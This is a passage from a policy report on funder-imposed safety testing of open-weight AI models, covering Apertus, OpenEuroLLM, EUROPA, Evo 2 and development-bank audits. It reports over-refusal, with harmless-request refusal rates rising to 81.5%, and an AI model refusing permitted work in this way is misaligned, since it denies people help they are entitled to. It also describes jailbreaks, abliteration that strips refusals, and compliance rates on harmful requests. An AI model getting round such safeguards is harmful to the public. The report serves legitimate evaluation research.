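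The team did not try very hard to improve this. For version 1.0, it declared jailbreak resistance out of scope and left it to whoever runs the model. For version 1.5, it says the main defence against misuse is the model's limited ability. This is a reasonable position for an open-weight model, but the defence weakens as the model improves, and the team plans regular updates with growing capabilities.

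The models also refused more harmless requests as training went on. On a benchmark of requests that only look harmful, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after its first round of instruction training to 81.5% by the end, and the larger model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. A model could reasonably refuse some of these requests, but most of the increase is probably excess caution. A funder that required a low HarmBench score would push developers further toward such caution for little gain in safety.

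The table also reports Olmo 3's hazardous knowledge and refusals, which are missing from the Olmo project's public summaries. A Swiss team could measure both without Ai2's permission because anyone can download the model. The team also tested Molmo 2, which complied with 25.1% of harmful requests that came with images, compared with 38.0% for the smaller Apertus model. A funder that can't add a condition to an existing award could pay someone else to run such tests, but only after release.

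### What the review leaves out

The biggest gap in the testing is biological weapons. Xu and colleagues' weapons scenario has a moderately skilled attacker who works at home and learns by asking the model questions. They leave out biological weapons because these need special equipment, and nuclear weapons because the parts are so hard to obtain and assemble. They say tests for these weapons matter for the most advanced models but are not a main concern for a medium-sized one.

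That reasoning holds for someone working in a kitchen, but it is weaker for a trained person with a laboratory, whom a model is more likely to help. The low WMDP score suggests that Apertus would not help such a person much, but the published score combines biology, chemistry and computer attacks, so it doesn't show how the model did on biology alone. Spiez Laboratory's remit included biology, so it may have assessed this, but the public can't tell whether it did.

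Testing the abliterated copies also covers only part of what an outsider could do. Removing refusals exposes information already in the model, but a determined group could train the model on hazardous material. The published account of the review describes no attempt at this. For a model as limited as Apertus, it may be enough to check that it adds little to what existing open models offer. For a stronger model, a funder should also ask for tests that include training on hazardous material.

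The team keeps its manual test criteria secret because a detailed list of what makes an answer useful to a weapon maker would itself help one. It offers the pre-release review on request. The secrecy is justified, but it means outside readers have to trust the team about which questions it asked, how many it asked, and how close the answers came to being dangerous. A funder such as CSCS or the ETH Board could ask for the full review in confidence, which would take almost no extra work because the team has already written it.

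Xu and colleagues report that their testing was incomplete at release. They had not finished one benchmark on how people relate to chatbots. They had tested suicide and self-harm only partly, because they could not be sure that their manual tests measured what they were meant to. They had not tested financial, legal or electoral advice.

Another weakness is that the technical report describing the laboratories' review came out in October, about three months after the weights became available for download. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin of how well the team documented its training data, dates the model's publication to 14 July 2026. Users had to accept an acceptable-use policy and share an email address before downloading, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model's download page. The team can therefore contact them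 about updates, but it can't stop them from passing on copies.

Finally, the project judges its own results. The safety lead makes a recommendation, and Xu and colleagues don't say who makes the final decision. The outside testers advise but cannot stop a release. When Orange Cyberdefense reported its findings, the Apertus safety team decided that they were not serious enough to block the model. That decision looks right, since the model was worse at hacking than others already available. But the procedure has not yet been tested on a case where a laboratory finds something worrying and the team, after using millions of GPU hours, disagrees. A grant condition could specify in advance who would decide in such a case.

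### A United Nations system built on Apertus

The Apertus team leaves some safeguards to the organisations that run the model. In July 2026 the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides computing services to UN bodies, published a joint test with EPFL of a system that uses Apertus, carried out before the system's public release. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan et al., 2026) examines a program that answers questions from a collection of World Bank documents. The program searches the documents for relevant passages and has Apertus write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. UNICC added filters that refuse unsuitable requests.

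The paper calls the evaluation independent, but one of its authors, Martin Jaggi of EPFL, is also a leader of the Apertus project. The researchers tested four things and ran the same tests on an otherwise identical system that used OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of Apertus.

Apertus had its weakest results in factual reliability, not in weapons or hacking. The system is supposed to decline questions that its documents can't answer, since an answer without evidence may be invented. Apertus declined such questions 49 to 51 percentage points less often than GPT-5. When it did have the documents, its answers resembled the reference answers as closely as GPT-5's did but were 15 to 27 points less accurate, mainly because it attributed facts to the wrong source. It also accepted 92.7% of the politically loaded false claims that testers slipped into questions. Even on topics where it had shown it could answer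 correctly, it accepted the false claim 53% of the time. It accepted left-leaning and right-leaning claims at about the same rate.

The Apertus system did better on HarmBench, where the official scoring model found that it complied with 7 of 320 harmful requests (2.19%), compared with none for GPT-5. Dandapani and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude drop from the 31.9% that the Apertus team had published for the model alone, which they describe as the rate for plain requests. In the version 1.0 report, though, that figure is the average over plain requests and jailbreaks, and the larger model's rate for plain requests was 10.3%. UNICC used the HarmBench requests without jailbreaks, so 10.3% is the fairer baseline and the drop is roughly fivefold.

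Even that may be too generous. The official scoring model could not score 47.5% of the Apertus answers because they were too long. A second scoring model, which could read all of them, put the rate at 12.81% for Apertus and 0.31% for GPT-5. The Apertus figure is no better than the published rate for Apertus without any filters, though the two are only roughly comparable because they come from different judges. The added safeguards may have helped a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which judge is right.

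A funder could learn from this evaluation that a condition requiring "a HarmBench score" should specify the requests, the jailbreaks and the judge, because the same system can score 2% or 13% depending on those choices. Tests of a finished system also don't show how the weights behave on their own, since anyone who downloads Apertus gets the model without the filters in UNICC's service. Only 94 of the 320 HarmBench requests concerned chemistry, biology or cybercrime, and the evaluation did not test what the model could do with its refusals removed. The evaluation is useful to an institution deciding whether to offer Apertus to the public, but it can't replace the review that the Apertus team and the federal laboratories carried out before release.

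## OpenEuroLLM, EUROPA and the duty to comply with the EU AI Act

The Apertus team tested its models for misuse although no funder appears to have asked. The European Union does address safety in its funding, by requiring developers to comply with the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Two projects work under this condition. OpenEuroLLM's 20 members build fully open models for Europe's languages. EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, won a competition in June 2026 to train a far larger open model on European supercomputers.

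The condition requires less than it seems to, because the Act requires dangerous-capability tests only for models classified as posing systemic risk. That classification depends mainly on how much computing was used to train the model. OpenEuroLLM's first model is far below the computing threshold. EUROPA's could fall on either side, depending on how Domyn designs it.

### The terms of OpenEuroLLM's grant

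OpenEuroLLM has a total budget of €37.4 million, according to *OpenEuroLLM*, a page from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which leads the project's evaluation work. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* puts the EU's share at €20.65 million. That money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The project began in early 2025 and is due to deliver its final models in January 2028.

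OpenEuroLLM's grant almost certainly came from a call that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in February 2024. The call, *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), offered up to €25 million to develop one open European model covering all the EU's official languages. The call's programme, budget and planned signing date of February 2025 all fit OpenEuroLLM.

The Commission dealt with testing in two places. It told applicants to pay attention to the model's performance, transparency and security "through appropriate testing procedures, in compliance with the future AI Act", and it listed "Validation of the safety of the deployable model, through appropriate testing procedures" among the indicators of the project's results. It did not name a test, a type of harm, a tester or a passing result. Neither passage mentions weapons or cyberattacks, or provides for withholding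 the weights after a bad test result.

The other indicators are much easier to check. They include the number of official languages in which the model scores well on a standard benchmark, the size of the training datasets and a transparency index that follows a standard method. A consortium could arguably meet the safety indicator with a refusal benchmark, a check for toxic language or a full set of dangerous-capability tests. Even so, the Commission asked for more than NSF asked of Ai2, and a Commission official who wanted a dangerous-capability test could argue that the indicator already covers one. The Commission amended two pages of the call in May 2024, including the page with the indicators, but according to the notice in the European Commission's *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning* (2024), the update did not change the topic's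 conditions.

Every proposal also had to pass an ethics review before the Commission funded it, and reviewers could add requirements that became part of the grant agreement. For AI projects, reviewers check human oversight, fairness, transparency and social impact. Technical experts separately assess robustness, which the Commission defines as a system's "reliability not to cause unintentional harm". That definition leaves out deliberate misuse, such as using a model to make a weapon. The reviewers also work from a written proposal, long before there is a model to test.

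The call lists committee opinions, notifications and legal authorisations as examples of ethics requirements. For the ethics rules, it refers recipients to Article 14 and Annex 5 of the European Commission's *General Model Grant Agreement for the Digital Europe Programme* (2023), the template for the contract they sign. The Commission's guidance for applicants, *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), starts from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. An ethics review of this kind can catch a discriminatory hiring tool, but it was not designed to test whether a language model has dangerous knowledge of virology.

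The Commission normally pays about 80% of a Digital Europe grant at the start. If recipients break the agreement, it can reduce the final amount and reclaim money already paid. But reclaiming money from a consortium spread over nine countries is harder than withholding the next instalment, as NSF could do with Ai2. If the Commission wanted a release gate in a grant like this, it would have to pay less in advance.

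To guard against foreign control, the Commission requires subcontractors on the grant to do their work in participating countries, so the consortium could not use the grant to pay for tests that an evaluator ran in the United States. It may accept free testing, as Apertus probably did from the Swiss federal laboratories, but it can't count the value of that work as a project cost.

Because of "security concerns", the Commission also planned for a European body to license the model only to European actors who met certain conditions. That body could also have refused to distribute a model that failed a test, although the Commission was probably thinking about foreign control, not weapons. OpenEuroLLM has instead published its first model under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone in the world use, change and share it. The release announcement doesn't mention a licensing body.

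### What OpenEuroLLM has tested

OpenEuroLLM's stated goals include more evaluation results in all EU languages, "including AI safety and alignment with the AI Act". The results it has announced so far are about language ability. The consortium's *First year progress and next steps* (March 2026) describes new datasets, small reference models and software for running evaluations on several supercomputers, but does not report a safety evaluation.

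The first official model, Prelude 9B, came out in early December 2026. OpenEuroLLM's release announcement, *Prelude 9B*, reports results on multilingual tests of reading, knowledge and grammar, with closer looks at German, Norwegian and Finnish. It mentions no safety test. It warns that Prelude "has not been instruction-tuned, aligned, or safety-filtered" and advises against using it as a chatbot without further work. This is good advice for a company building a product, but it does not stop someone who wants an unfiltered model.

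Prelude is a base model, meaning that it continues text and has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions. It has no safeguards to remove, so it would be unusually easy to test for dangerous knowledge. The consortium could have run WMDP, the question set the Apertus team used, directly on the published weights.

The result would probably have been reassuring. In *Prelude 9B*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the consortium's published German scores and found that Prelude did better on average than the smaller Apertus and Olmo models, but worse than Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5. Anyone could already download a model at least as capable in German, so Prelude's marginal risk is probably small. General scores are only a rough guide to hazardous knowledge, though, as Qwen3.5's low WMDP score showed.

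OpenEuroLLM plans to report on evaluation much later. *OELLM's Deliverables* lists a report on the project's findings about "multilingual and regulatory aspects", due on 31 January 2028, the same day as the final models. Unless the evaluators share their results earlier, the report can't affect the decision to release those models. By then, people will have been using Prelude for more than a year. A training report with the details needed for "regulatory compliance" is also due that day. The Commission could have made the evaluation report useful for release decisions by asking for a version with each model.

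Hajic, who coordinates the project, included the line "Models released based on evaluation results" in his slides about it, which is the closest the project comes to announcing a release gate. The rest of the slide covers standard benchmarks, tests written in each language and ways to keep test questions out of the training data, so "evaluation results" probably refers to measures of quality. But a team that already checks scores before publishing would only need to add a test for hazardous knowledge.

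There will be other chances to add a testing condition. The consortium expects to release a version of Prelude with further training within weeks, and a model with 32 billion parameters comes next. In March it said its final models would need more computing time than it had secured. Most of that time comes from EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers. EuroHPC could require test results before it grants the next allocation.

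### The terms of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge

EUROPA is funded almost entirely with computing time. The Commission and EuroHPC launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026 to choose one project that would train a very large open model. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. As of 2026, EuroHPC had bought 12 supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

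*AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from the Italian computing centre Cineca, lists the main requirements. The model had to have at least 400 billion parameters and a modular design, and applicants had to have already built models with more than 100 billion parameters. They also had to show "Full alignment with the EU AI Act and Open Science principles", including open weights. *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, from DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, likewise tells applicants to commit to complying with the Act. None of these announcements mentions a test for dangerous capabilities or any other safety test. The detailed terms are in a guide for applicants, and the agreement with the winner could also add requirements.

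In *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the European Commission announced that Domyn's consortium had won and described a model that would be openly available and perform at the forefront of global AI. Domyn (2026) promised "sovereign, transparent and governable AI systems" in its own statement but did not mention safety testing.

Testing matters more for EUROPA than for Prelude. Developers of modest models can point out that stronger open models already exist, as the Apertus team did. EUROPA's sponsors want it to beat the best systems in the world, and if it does, Domyn won't be able to make that argument. The model would then probably have capabilities that people couldn't already download, and only a test could show whether these included help with biology or hacking.

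The challenge also makes openness a condition of the award, whereas NSF left that decision to Ai2. A bad test result would therefore be more awkward for Domyn than for Ai2, and EuroHPC and the Commission have more reason to agree in advance that such a result would justify delaying or withholding the weights.

### What the Act requires of an open model

The Act's special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, took effect in August 2025. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that companies had until August 2026 to comply. Under the Act, the Commission can fine providers from that date, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

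An ordinary provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for respecting copyright
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The Act exempts open-source providers from both kinds of documentation. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and usage information under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model. The exemption doesn't cover the copyright policy or the training summary. Cornelißen reports that Prelude's model card, the page that accompanies the download, includes the summary. The EU's condition therefore requires OpenEuroLLM to document where its data came from, but not to provide evidence of what the model can do.

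The exemption suits open developers, who publish most of this information anyway. It might not have covered the original call's scheme, under which a European body would have licensed the model only to approved European users. In that case, OpenEuroLLM would have had more paperwork but still no duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

The open-source exemption does not apply to a model that counts as posing systemic risk. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate such a model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

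A voluntary code of practice sets out how a company can meet these duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the code's rules on systemic risk, which cover risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting. Companies that sign it agree to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and they send the Commission a report by the time the model goes on the market. This is close to a release gate, except that the developer judges its own results.

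The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order is a threat to a company that sells access to a model on its own servers, but it comes too late for open weights that people have already downloaded.

The Commission's directorate-general for digital policy supervises these rules and also ran the call that probably funded OpenEuroLLM. The funder can therefore draw on colleagues who know what a good evaluation looks like. But officials who have promoted a model as proof that Europe can compete may be slow to announce that it poses a systemic risk.

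### Which funded models cross the threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations (basic additions and multiplications), the **systemic-risk threshold**. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of parameters, benchmark results and number of users.

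Outsiders can estimate the computing for a training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six.

OpenEuroLLM's web page *Prelude 9B* lists 9.095 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens for the model. That works out to about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly one-eighteenth of the threshold. The table compares this with a run the size of Apertus's and three hypothetical runs, all on 15 trillion tokens.

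| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | No |
| OpenEuroLLM's next model, if trained on 15 trillion tokens | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | No |
| Apertus, larger version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 400-billion-parameter model, dense | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
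| 400-billion-parameter model, mixture-of-experts | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

The last two rows show why EUROPA is hard to classify. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many specialised blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so the number of operations needed to train it depends on the active parameters, not the total. Two models with 400 billion parameters each can therefore differ tenfold in training operations. The Commission's call recommends mixture-of-experts designs because they are efficient, which steers the winner toward staying below the threshold, where the Act requires no tests.

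Trained on 15 trillion tokens, the model would cross the threshold if it used more than about 111 billion parameters per token. With 40 billion active parameters, Domyn would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens to cross it. The Commission asked for capacity "equivalent to" at least 400 billion parameters, which allows some flexibility even on total size.

EUROPA's whole award probably provides somewhere around 10^25 operations, which is the threshold. Performing that many in a year takes about 3.2 × 10^17 operations per second. An NVIDIA H100, a common chip for training AI, peaks at about 10^15 per second in the number format developers usually use. If a training run achieves 40% of that peak, about 800 H100s working all year would reach the threshold. JUPITER has about 24,000 broadly similar chips, 2.5% of which is 600, and EuroHPC's other machines would add to this.

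Domyn can't use all of that for one run, because it also needs time for experiments and failed attempts, which Ai2 estimates can take most of a training effort. Unless Domyn adds a lot of its own computing, the final run will probably stay under the threshold, even if the model is as good as the Commission hopes.

The formula covers only the main training run, while the Act's preamble counts all the computing that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The true total for Apertus is therefore probably a little above 6.3 × 10^24. The gap could be large for a model that gets a lot of extra training to improve its reasoning, and a developer near the threshold would need proper records of its computing use to know whether its model is over it. EuroHPC will have such records for any training on its own machines.

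### What the condition leaves untested

A grant condition that requires only compliance with the Act leaves most publicly funded open models untested for dangerous capabilities. Nobody would have to test Prelude for knowledge of how to modify a virus, or a 32-billion-parameter successor for the ability to find flaws in software. A developer could release a model the size of the larger Apertus in the EU without running any of the checks that the Swiss team ran. The condition would require tests for a dense model with 400 billion parameters, but the Commission is unlikely to receive one because it encourages efficient designs.

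TildeOpen, another European open model, has 30 billion parameters and was trained on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. LUMI's operators describe the model as developed in line with the Act and the code of practice. By the formula above, a dense model of that size would need more than 55 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so their description could be completely accurate even if nobody had tested whether TildeOpen would help with weapons or hacking.

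The amount of computing used in training is also a poor proxy for some of the dangers that should worry a research funder. A small model trained on biological data might contain more knowledge about pathogens than a much larger chatbot, and a narrow scientific model may not count as general-purpose under the Act at all. Small models also keep improving, as Ai2's Molmo 2 showed. A fixed threshold would apply equally to a 2023 model and a 2026 model trained with the same amount of computing, though the newer one is likely to be much more capable.

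A grant condition that relies on a law also changes when the law does. The Commission wrote its 2024 call before the Act was final, so applicants committed to rules they could not yet read in their finished form. The Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but a later change could raise the threshold. A funder relying on the Act for its testing condition would then lose part of that condition without having decided to.

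The reference to the Act has some value because it takes the funder no effort to write, a regulator enforces the Act, and developers avoid two conflicting sets of rules. A funder can keep the reference and add requirements, because a grant agreement may ask for more than the law does. The Commission could, for example, apply the Act's evaluation duty to any funded model whose weights the recipient plans to publish, however much compute was used to train it. The OpenEuroLLM call already asked for the model's safety to be validated, so the Commission would mainly have needed to name the harms to test for and require the results before the weights were released.

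## Evo 2 and the evaluations paid for by foundations and development banks

Private donors and the chipmaker NVIDIA paid for Evo 2, an open model of DNA that anyone can download. Its developers left dangerous data out of the training and tested the resulting model, though no funder appears to have required either step. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to Latin America and the Caribbean, has paid for an outside audit of an AI system used in hospitals and published the findings. That system was a finished product, not an open model, but the bank's experience is useful to any funder that wants a test and must decide what to do with the results.

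### Who paid for Evo 2

Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, roughly as a chatbot predicts the next word in a text. This lets it estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease and write new sequences. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Palo Alto, California, built it with NVIDIA and scientists from three universities. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) announced the release of the weights, training data and code, which makes Evo 2 fully open in the same sense as Olmo.

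Arc started with $650 million in donations, according to BioSpace's *New Non-Profit Snags Three Big Name Research Partnerships*. Its founding donors include Patrick Collison, who co-founded Arc and the payments company Stripe, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. NVIDIA gave the project cloud access to 2,000 of its H100 chips, and later contributed computing to Ai2 as well.

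Arc gives its own investigators what it calls "no-strings-attached" funding, a phrase that doesn't cover any terms donors set for Arc. In *Arc Discoveries*, however, Collison calls Evo 2 the result of "ambitious high-level planning and funding", unlike discoveries that scientists make by following their own interests. Arc's leaders could therefore have made safety testing a condition of the project. But Collison is also an author of the Evo 2 paper, so such a condition would have been partly self-imposed.

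NVIDIA had more leverage as an outsider because the project needed its chips, but its scientists also helped build the model. Arc, NVIDIA and Collison don't mention anyone setting a safety condition in their accounts of the project.

### What the developers left out

Evo 2's developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Brian Hie, the Stanford chemical engineer who co-led the project, said in Stanford Report's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology* (2025) that the aim was to stop people from using Evo 2 to create new or more dangerous diseases. Arc Institute credits the choice to the scientists and says the laboratory of Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor of medicine and co-author, advised them on responsible release.

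According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), the team's tests showed that leaving out the data weakened Evo 2's ability to model human viruses and make predictions about them. In red-teaming, the sequences Evo 2 wrote for proteins from disease-causing viruses were "effectively random". The Apertus team, by comparison, measured hazardous knowledge but used no data filter meant to remove it.

A model trained without data on human viruses is also less useful to scientists who study them, for example to develop vaccines. A funder that required every grantee to leave out such data would be making a scientific choice as well as a safety one. A funder might reasonably exempt a vaccine project that kept its weights private.

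Evo 2 is still capable in other areas. Arc scientists used it to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 attacked the intended bacteria and left unrelated strains alone. Viruses like these might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. A funder could not judge this ability with WMDP or another multiple-choice test, because Evo 2 generates DNA sequences rather than answers. The funder would need specialists who can analyse the sequences.

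A later study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, concludes that leaving data out of training may not be a very effective safeguard on its own. Funders should therefore ask for tests of the finished model as well as limits on its training data.

In their accounts, the developers don't name any outside laboratory that tested Evo 2 before release, or anyone outside the project whose approval they needed. Hie told Stanford Report that the team felt it had to share the model quickly because it could help with human disease. Nature published the paper in March 2026, about a year after the weights came out. By then, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

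Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, argue that this is a general problem. Biosecurity has long relied on checks at visible points, where a funder could review a proposal, a biosafety committee could examine a protocol or a journal could stop a paper. With biological AI, other research groups may already be using a model before any of them looks at what it can do.

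They propose an "embargo window", a pause before release in which outside experts test the model and strengthen defences. The pause would end when specified work was complete, such as an audit or an update to the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA. They consider a fixed 30 days, the limit in the White House order on cyber testing, a poor measure of readiness in biology. A funder could set the same kind of condition for release, but it would probably still need a final deadline so that a slow tester couldn't hold up a harmless model indefinitely.

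### How few biological models have safeguards

Evo 2 is unusual among biological AI models in having any documented safeguard. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The research group Epoch AI did the survey for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Only 3.2% of the models had a documented safeguard, such as filtered training data or limits on who could use the model. A documented risk assessment from before release existed for 2.5%, and 2.3% had a test for risky abilities.

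Most of the models with safeguards are large general-purpose language models from leading companies, which Epoch AI included because of their extensive knowledge of biology. Of these language models, 95% have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

Epoch AI used language models to find and read the papers, then checked every reported safeguard by hand. It reviewed only 72 models fully by hand, so it may have missed some safeguards, and it could not count steps that developers took but never described. Many of the models probably need no safeguard. Epoch AI also warns that a safeguard does not rule out misuse.

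Funders have a reason to act on the survey because universities built most of these models. Academic groups depend heavily on grants and lack the kind of testing policies that large AI companies write for themselves. Funders can therefore require testing from developers whom neither company policy nor most AI law covers.

The EU AI Act, for example, would probably not require a dangerous-capability test for Evo 2. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the formula in the previous section, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the Act's systemic-risk threshold. Epoch AI found no biology-specific training run much larger than this, and thinks progress in biological AI depends more on data than on computing power.

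Testing every biological model would waste a lot of money. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools on their potential for misuse. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that someone should assess the tool individually. The other 29, about half, received neither rating.

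A funder could use ratings like these to decide which applicants must budget for a test. RAND is building a regularly updated version and a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own models. RAND says the calculator will not work as a safety certificate, so a funder should use it only to sort proposals. The funder would also have to apply the testing requirement to projects that adapt an existing model, since about one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey were made that way.

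### One published audit and two unreleased ones

Development funders have more experience evaluating AI systems already in use. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a decade of such work in Latin America, Africa and Asia by Eticas, the auditing organisation that Galdon Clavell represents. It reports fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed systems across these regions in ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

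The IDB commissioned one of the audits, which examined Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient is likely to get worse. By 2021, the system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. Eticas analysed 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital. It found that, by design, the system predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, to miss fewer patients in danger.

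The system worked less well for young women than for young men. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of its warnings about men were correct, compared with 39.3% of those about women. It also missed young women in danger more often than the audit's standard allowed. Eticas recommended that hospitals tell their staff about this, and the bank published the full report in 2021.

In 2020 the bank also had Eticas run an ethics screening of AI systems whose developers wanted money to expand during the COVID-19 pandemic. The bank later adopted the screening as a standing internal tool. This is closer to a grant condition than a single audit is, because the bank can use it on each new application. Like the EU's ethics review, however, it would come before a new model exists.

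The other two audits covered national systems, one that predicts which children are at risk and one that matches job seekers to vacancies. Eticas completed both audits, but the institutions that commissioned them never released the reports. Galdon Clavell and Magaard summarise the findings but, because of confidentiality obligations, don't name the countries.

The child-welfare system scored 3.9 million children. Its developers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94, which is the chance that the model ranks a random child who was later separated from their family above a random child who was not. But only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated, and at the cut-off caseworkers used, the system identified 73% of them and rated the rest as not at risk. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had left that age group out of its training and testing.

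An international institution that had funded the child-welfare system prompted that audit and helped Eticas get broad access to the data. But the public never saw the report, and Eticas does not know whether anyone acted on its recommendations. Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider it more alarming than the Robot Laura audit. If a funder discusses publication only after the results arrive, everyone involved has a reason to refuse.

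Eticas also carried out 13 lighter assessments between 2022 and 2026 with GIZ, the German development agency, which was supporting the projects. The projects included a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool for estimating coffee yields in Uganda. The teams shared their code, data and models willingly. Because most projects were at an early stage, many of the fixes were cheap, such as removing farmers' personal details from records before publishing them. But teams got no reward for making the fixes, such as a certificate or better access to funding, and nobody required them to make any.

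### Five commitments for funders

Galdon Clavell and Magaard ask funders to make five commitments:

- Make independent evaluation a condition of funding, in proportion to the system's power over people, and pay for it from the project's own budget. The evaluation should continue from design through deployment.
- Evaluate a system's effects on people instead of the model alone, with help from local experts and communities.
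- Add AI risk to the vetting and impact evaluations that the funder already runs.
- Put publication in the contract before anyone knows the findings.
- Pay for open evaluation tools that work with any model, not tools that depend on one vendor.

They also want evaluators based in the regions where the systems operate, so that the conditions don't just create work for firms in rich countries.

The budget advice applies to open models with little change, and would have suited NSF's award to Ai2. The publication advice needs an exception, because a detailed account of a model's dangerous ability could help an attacker. A funder could publish the method and conclusion and keep the rest confidential, which would still tell the public more than it has learned from Spiez Laboratory's review of Apertus.

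The advice to evaluate effects instead of models doesn't suit an open model. A hospital can stop using Robot Laura after a bad audit, and auditors can learn a lot from patient records. Arc can't recall Evo 2, so any test that could have stopped its release had to come before there were effects to measure. Marginal risk is also a better guide to how much testing an open model needs than its power over people, since it may have no official users.

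Galdon Clavell and Magaard also have a commercial interest in their advice. Eticas has a business arm that sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. A rule requiring independent evaluation would bring such firms more work. Readers can check the Robot Laura findings because the bank published them, but they have only Eticas's account of the two unreleased audits. The paper also gives no prices to support its claim that the evaluations were inexpensive.

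### What foundations and development banks require

Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, most of it through about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, which sets safeguards for the projects the bank finances, does not mention AI. The Equator Principles are a precedent for such conditions in lending. Since 2003, banks that adopt them have required borrowers to assess a project's environmental and social impact.

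Among the newer philanthropic programmes, Current AI began at the 2025 AI summit in Paris with $400 million and aims for $2.5 billion over five years. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, has pledged $500 million over five years, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has committed $73.5 million to 144 organisations. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no requirement by any of the three that deployed systems be independently evaluated. They say that major philanthropic programmes ask applicants to show awareness of responsible AI, a weaker requirement than a testing plan.

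The Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership with Anthropic in May 2026 for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. Part of the support is credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that the projects would depend on one company's model and on benchmarks it developed. They propose that the partners pay for independent evaluation and for tests that work with any model.

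Private grant agreements may still contain testing clauses, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard were looking for evaluations of deployed systems, not dangerous-capability tests. The lack of a testing condition has probably mattered little for open models so far, because the three new programmes have mostly paid for policy research, advocacy, journalism and public education. It would matter much more if one of them paid for a model like Evo 2, because the developer's own judgement might then be the only check before release.

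## Biosafety terms in research grants

Funders have attached safety conditions to biology research for much longer than to AI research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued its first rules on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of genetic material, nearly 50 years ago. NIH is a funder, not a regulator, so it applies its rules to laboratories through the terms of its grants. A funding agency that wanted open AI models tested would be in much the same position. Since May 2025 the US government has replaced, or begun to replace, all of its main biosafety terms.

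### The NIH Guidelines

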